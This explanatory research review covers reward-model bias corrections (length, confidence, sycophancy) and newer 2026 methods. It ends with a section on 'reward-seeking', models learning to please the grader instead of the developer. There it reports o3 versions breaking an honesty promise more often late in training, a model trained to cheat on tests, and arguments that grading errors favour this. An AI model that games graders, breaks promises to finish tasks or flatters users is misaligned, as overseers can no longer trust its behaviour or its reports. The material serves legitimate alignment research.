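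Suppose a reward model adds 0.405 for a long answer and 0.405 for a confident one, and a developer removes the reward for length. If the reference model writes long and short answers equally often, and half of each are confident, then at β = 0.1 the tuned model is confident 98% of the time both before and after the correction. Now suppose the reference model writes only long hesitant answers and short confident ones, in equal numbers. Before the correction, both kinds receive 0.405, so the tuned model is confident half the time. Afterwards, only the confident answers receive a reward, and their share rises to 98%. The reward model and the audit set are the same in both cases, so every score on that set is the same too.

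The proof shows that audit scores can mislead, but not how often they do. To check a particular case, the developer has to tune a model once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, then compare the two models' answers on true quality and every other unwanted feature. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is enough to classify the correction, which follows almost directly from how they define the categories. In practice, they recommend using at least two reference models from different families and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, is an alternative that takes less compute. Neither method can rule out a shift to an unmeasured feature.

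They also retested two published corrections for length on five reward models. One correction cut the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original preference for longer or shorter answers. Using the corrected rewards to choose answers to school mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model.

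The researchers then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them in the retest. Twelve reported that the tuned model's answers improved, but not whether other unwanted features had changed. The other 13 didn't measure the quality of the tuned model's answers. None reported enough to establish success in the strict sense, although many of the corrections may have worked.

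Penalising long answers might lead a model to substitute sycophancy for length. In 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a reward for brevity could favour them. In the tuning experiment, however, the length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy.

### Three newer corrections

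Methods published in 2026 differ in how far they meet this standard. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the preferred answer in each training pair to neutralise features such as formatting and wordiness. If the edit changes the reward model's preference a lot, the pair gets less weight. *UNMASK* used similar edits to find cues, but *DynaCF* repeats the test as the reward model learns. Calculating the weights only once, before training, gave worse results than ordinary training.

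The method raised a small reward model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard part of a benchmark, where style favours the wrong answer. The model still scored about 91% on the easy part, so misleading style probably still caused many of its mistakes. All the reported gains are on fixed benchmarks, which can't rule out substitution.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reward a wanted feature instead of penalising unwanted ones. They train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from the answer, on the theory that a relevant answer contains more information about the prompt than flattery or padding does. Adding this signal raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 83.2% to 86.8%. In best-of-N selection, it also led to shorter answers that won more often after adjustment for length.

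The signal is also biased, because it can score a dangerous answer to a harmful request as more relevant than a refusal. It is therefore switched off when it conflicts too strongly with the human preference.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete test of the three. Its reward model splits the representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one of them. A second network tries to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training removes from that part whatever helps the prediction, so nobody has to name the cue. Tuning language models with the resulting rewards improved their performance, and the researchers also found less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

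They call the part that determines the reward "causal", but preference data alone can't justify the name. If people choose longer answers 60% of the time, length helps to predict their choices, and nothing in the data shows that length is irrelevant. Other researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to reward models, but a person still has to judge which features should count.

### Pleasing the grader

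Human approval is no longer the only source of reward. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes training in which models also practise on about a million tasks, many of which a program can check. Lambert says that reinforcement learning now tends to use more computing power than the initial training on text. A cue such as length may help on some of these tasks and hurt on others, but working out what the grader will reward helps on all of them, whether the grader is a reward model or a program that runs tests.

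*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is normally invisible because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer.

To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and in the other these preferences are reversed. The researchers used training rather than a prompt to convey these claims because a capable model might recognise a test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted to see.

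One study tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
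| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers also used harmless preferences about programming style, such as double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, but their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties. The later versions were therefore probably not just more influenced by documents of any kind. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

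Training a different model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The finding may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The evidence is limited because this was a course project on one model, but others can check it more easily than the first study because the code and models are public.

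Reward-seeking is harder to train away than a preference for length. A developer can discourage long answers by adding examples in which the short answer gets the higher reward. A model that correctly works out what the grader rewards will choose the short answer in those examples and get full reward, so training doesn't push it to change its strategy. In image-classifier terms, the grader's expected approval is a cue with no exceptions, as long as the model predicts it correctly.

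Variety in training normally helps against shortcuts, but here it may make the problem worse. Suppose a model gets 10,000 rewarded attempts, spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be rewarded at most 1,000 times, while a strategy that works on every kind, such as reward-seeking, can be rewarded all 10,000 times. With 1,000 kinds of task, each narrow trick can be rewarded at most 10 times. A general strategy that is rare at first therefore has a better chance of overtaking the narrow ones when training is more varied. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to become dominant.

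Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It aims to test arguments about these pressures, most of which are still qualitative, against measurements. Variety in training tasks is unlikely to be the only pressure that matters, because pleasing the grader and doing what the developer intends both work across tasks, so variety alone doesn't favour the first over the second. Grading errors do favour pleasing the grader. If the grader accepts a program that passes the tests without solving the problem, a reward-seeking model gets the reward and a model that follows the developer's intention may not.
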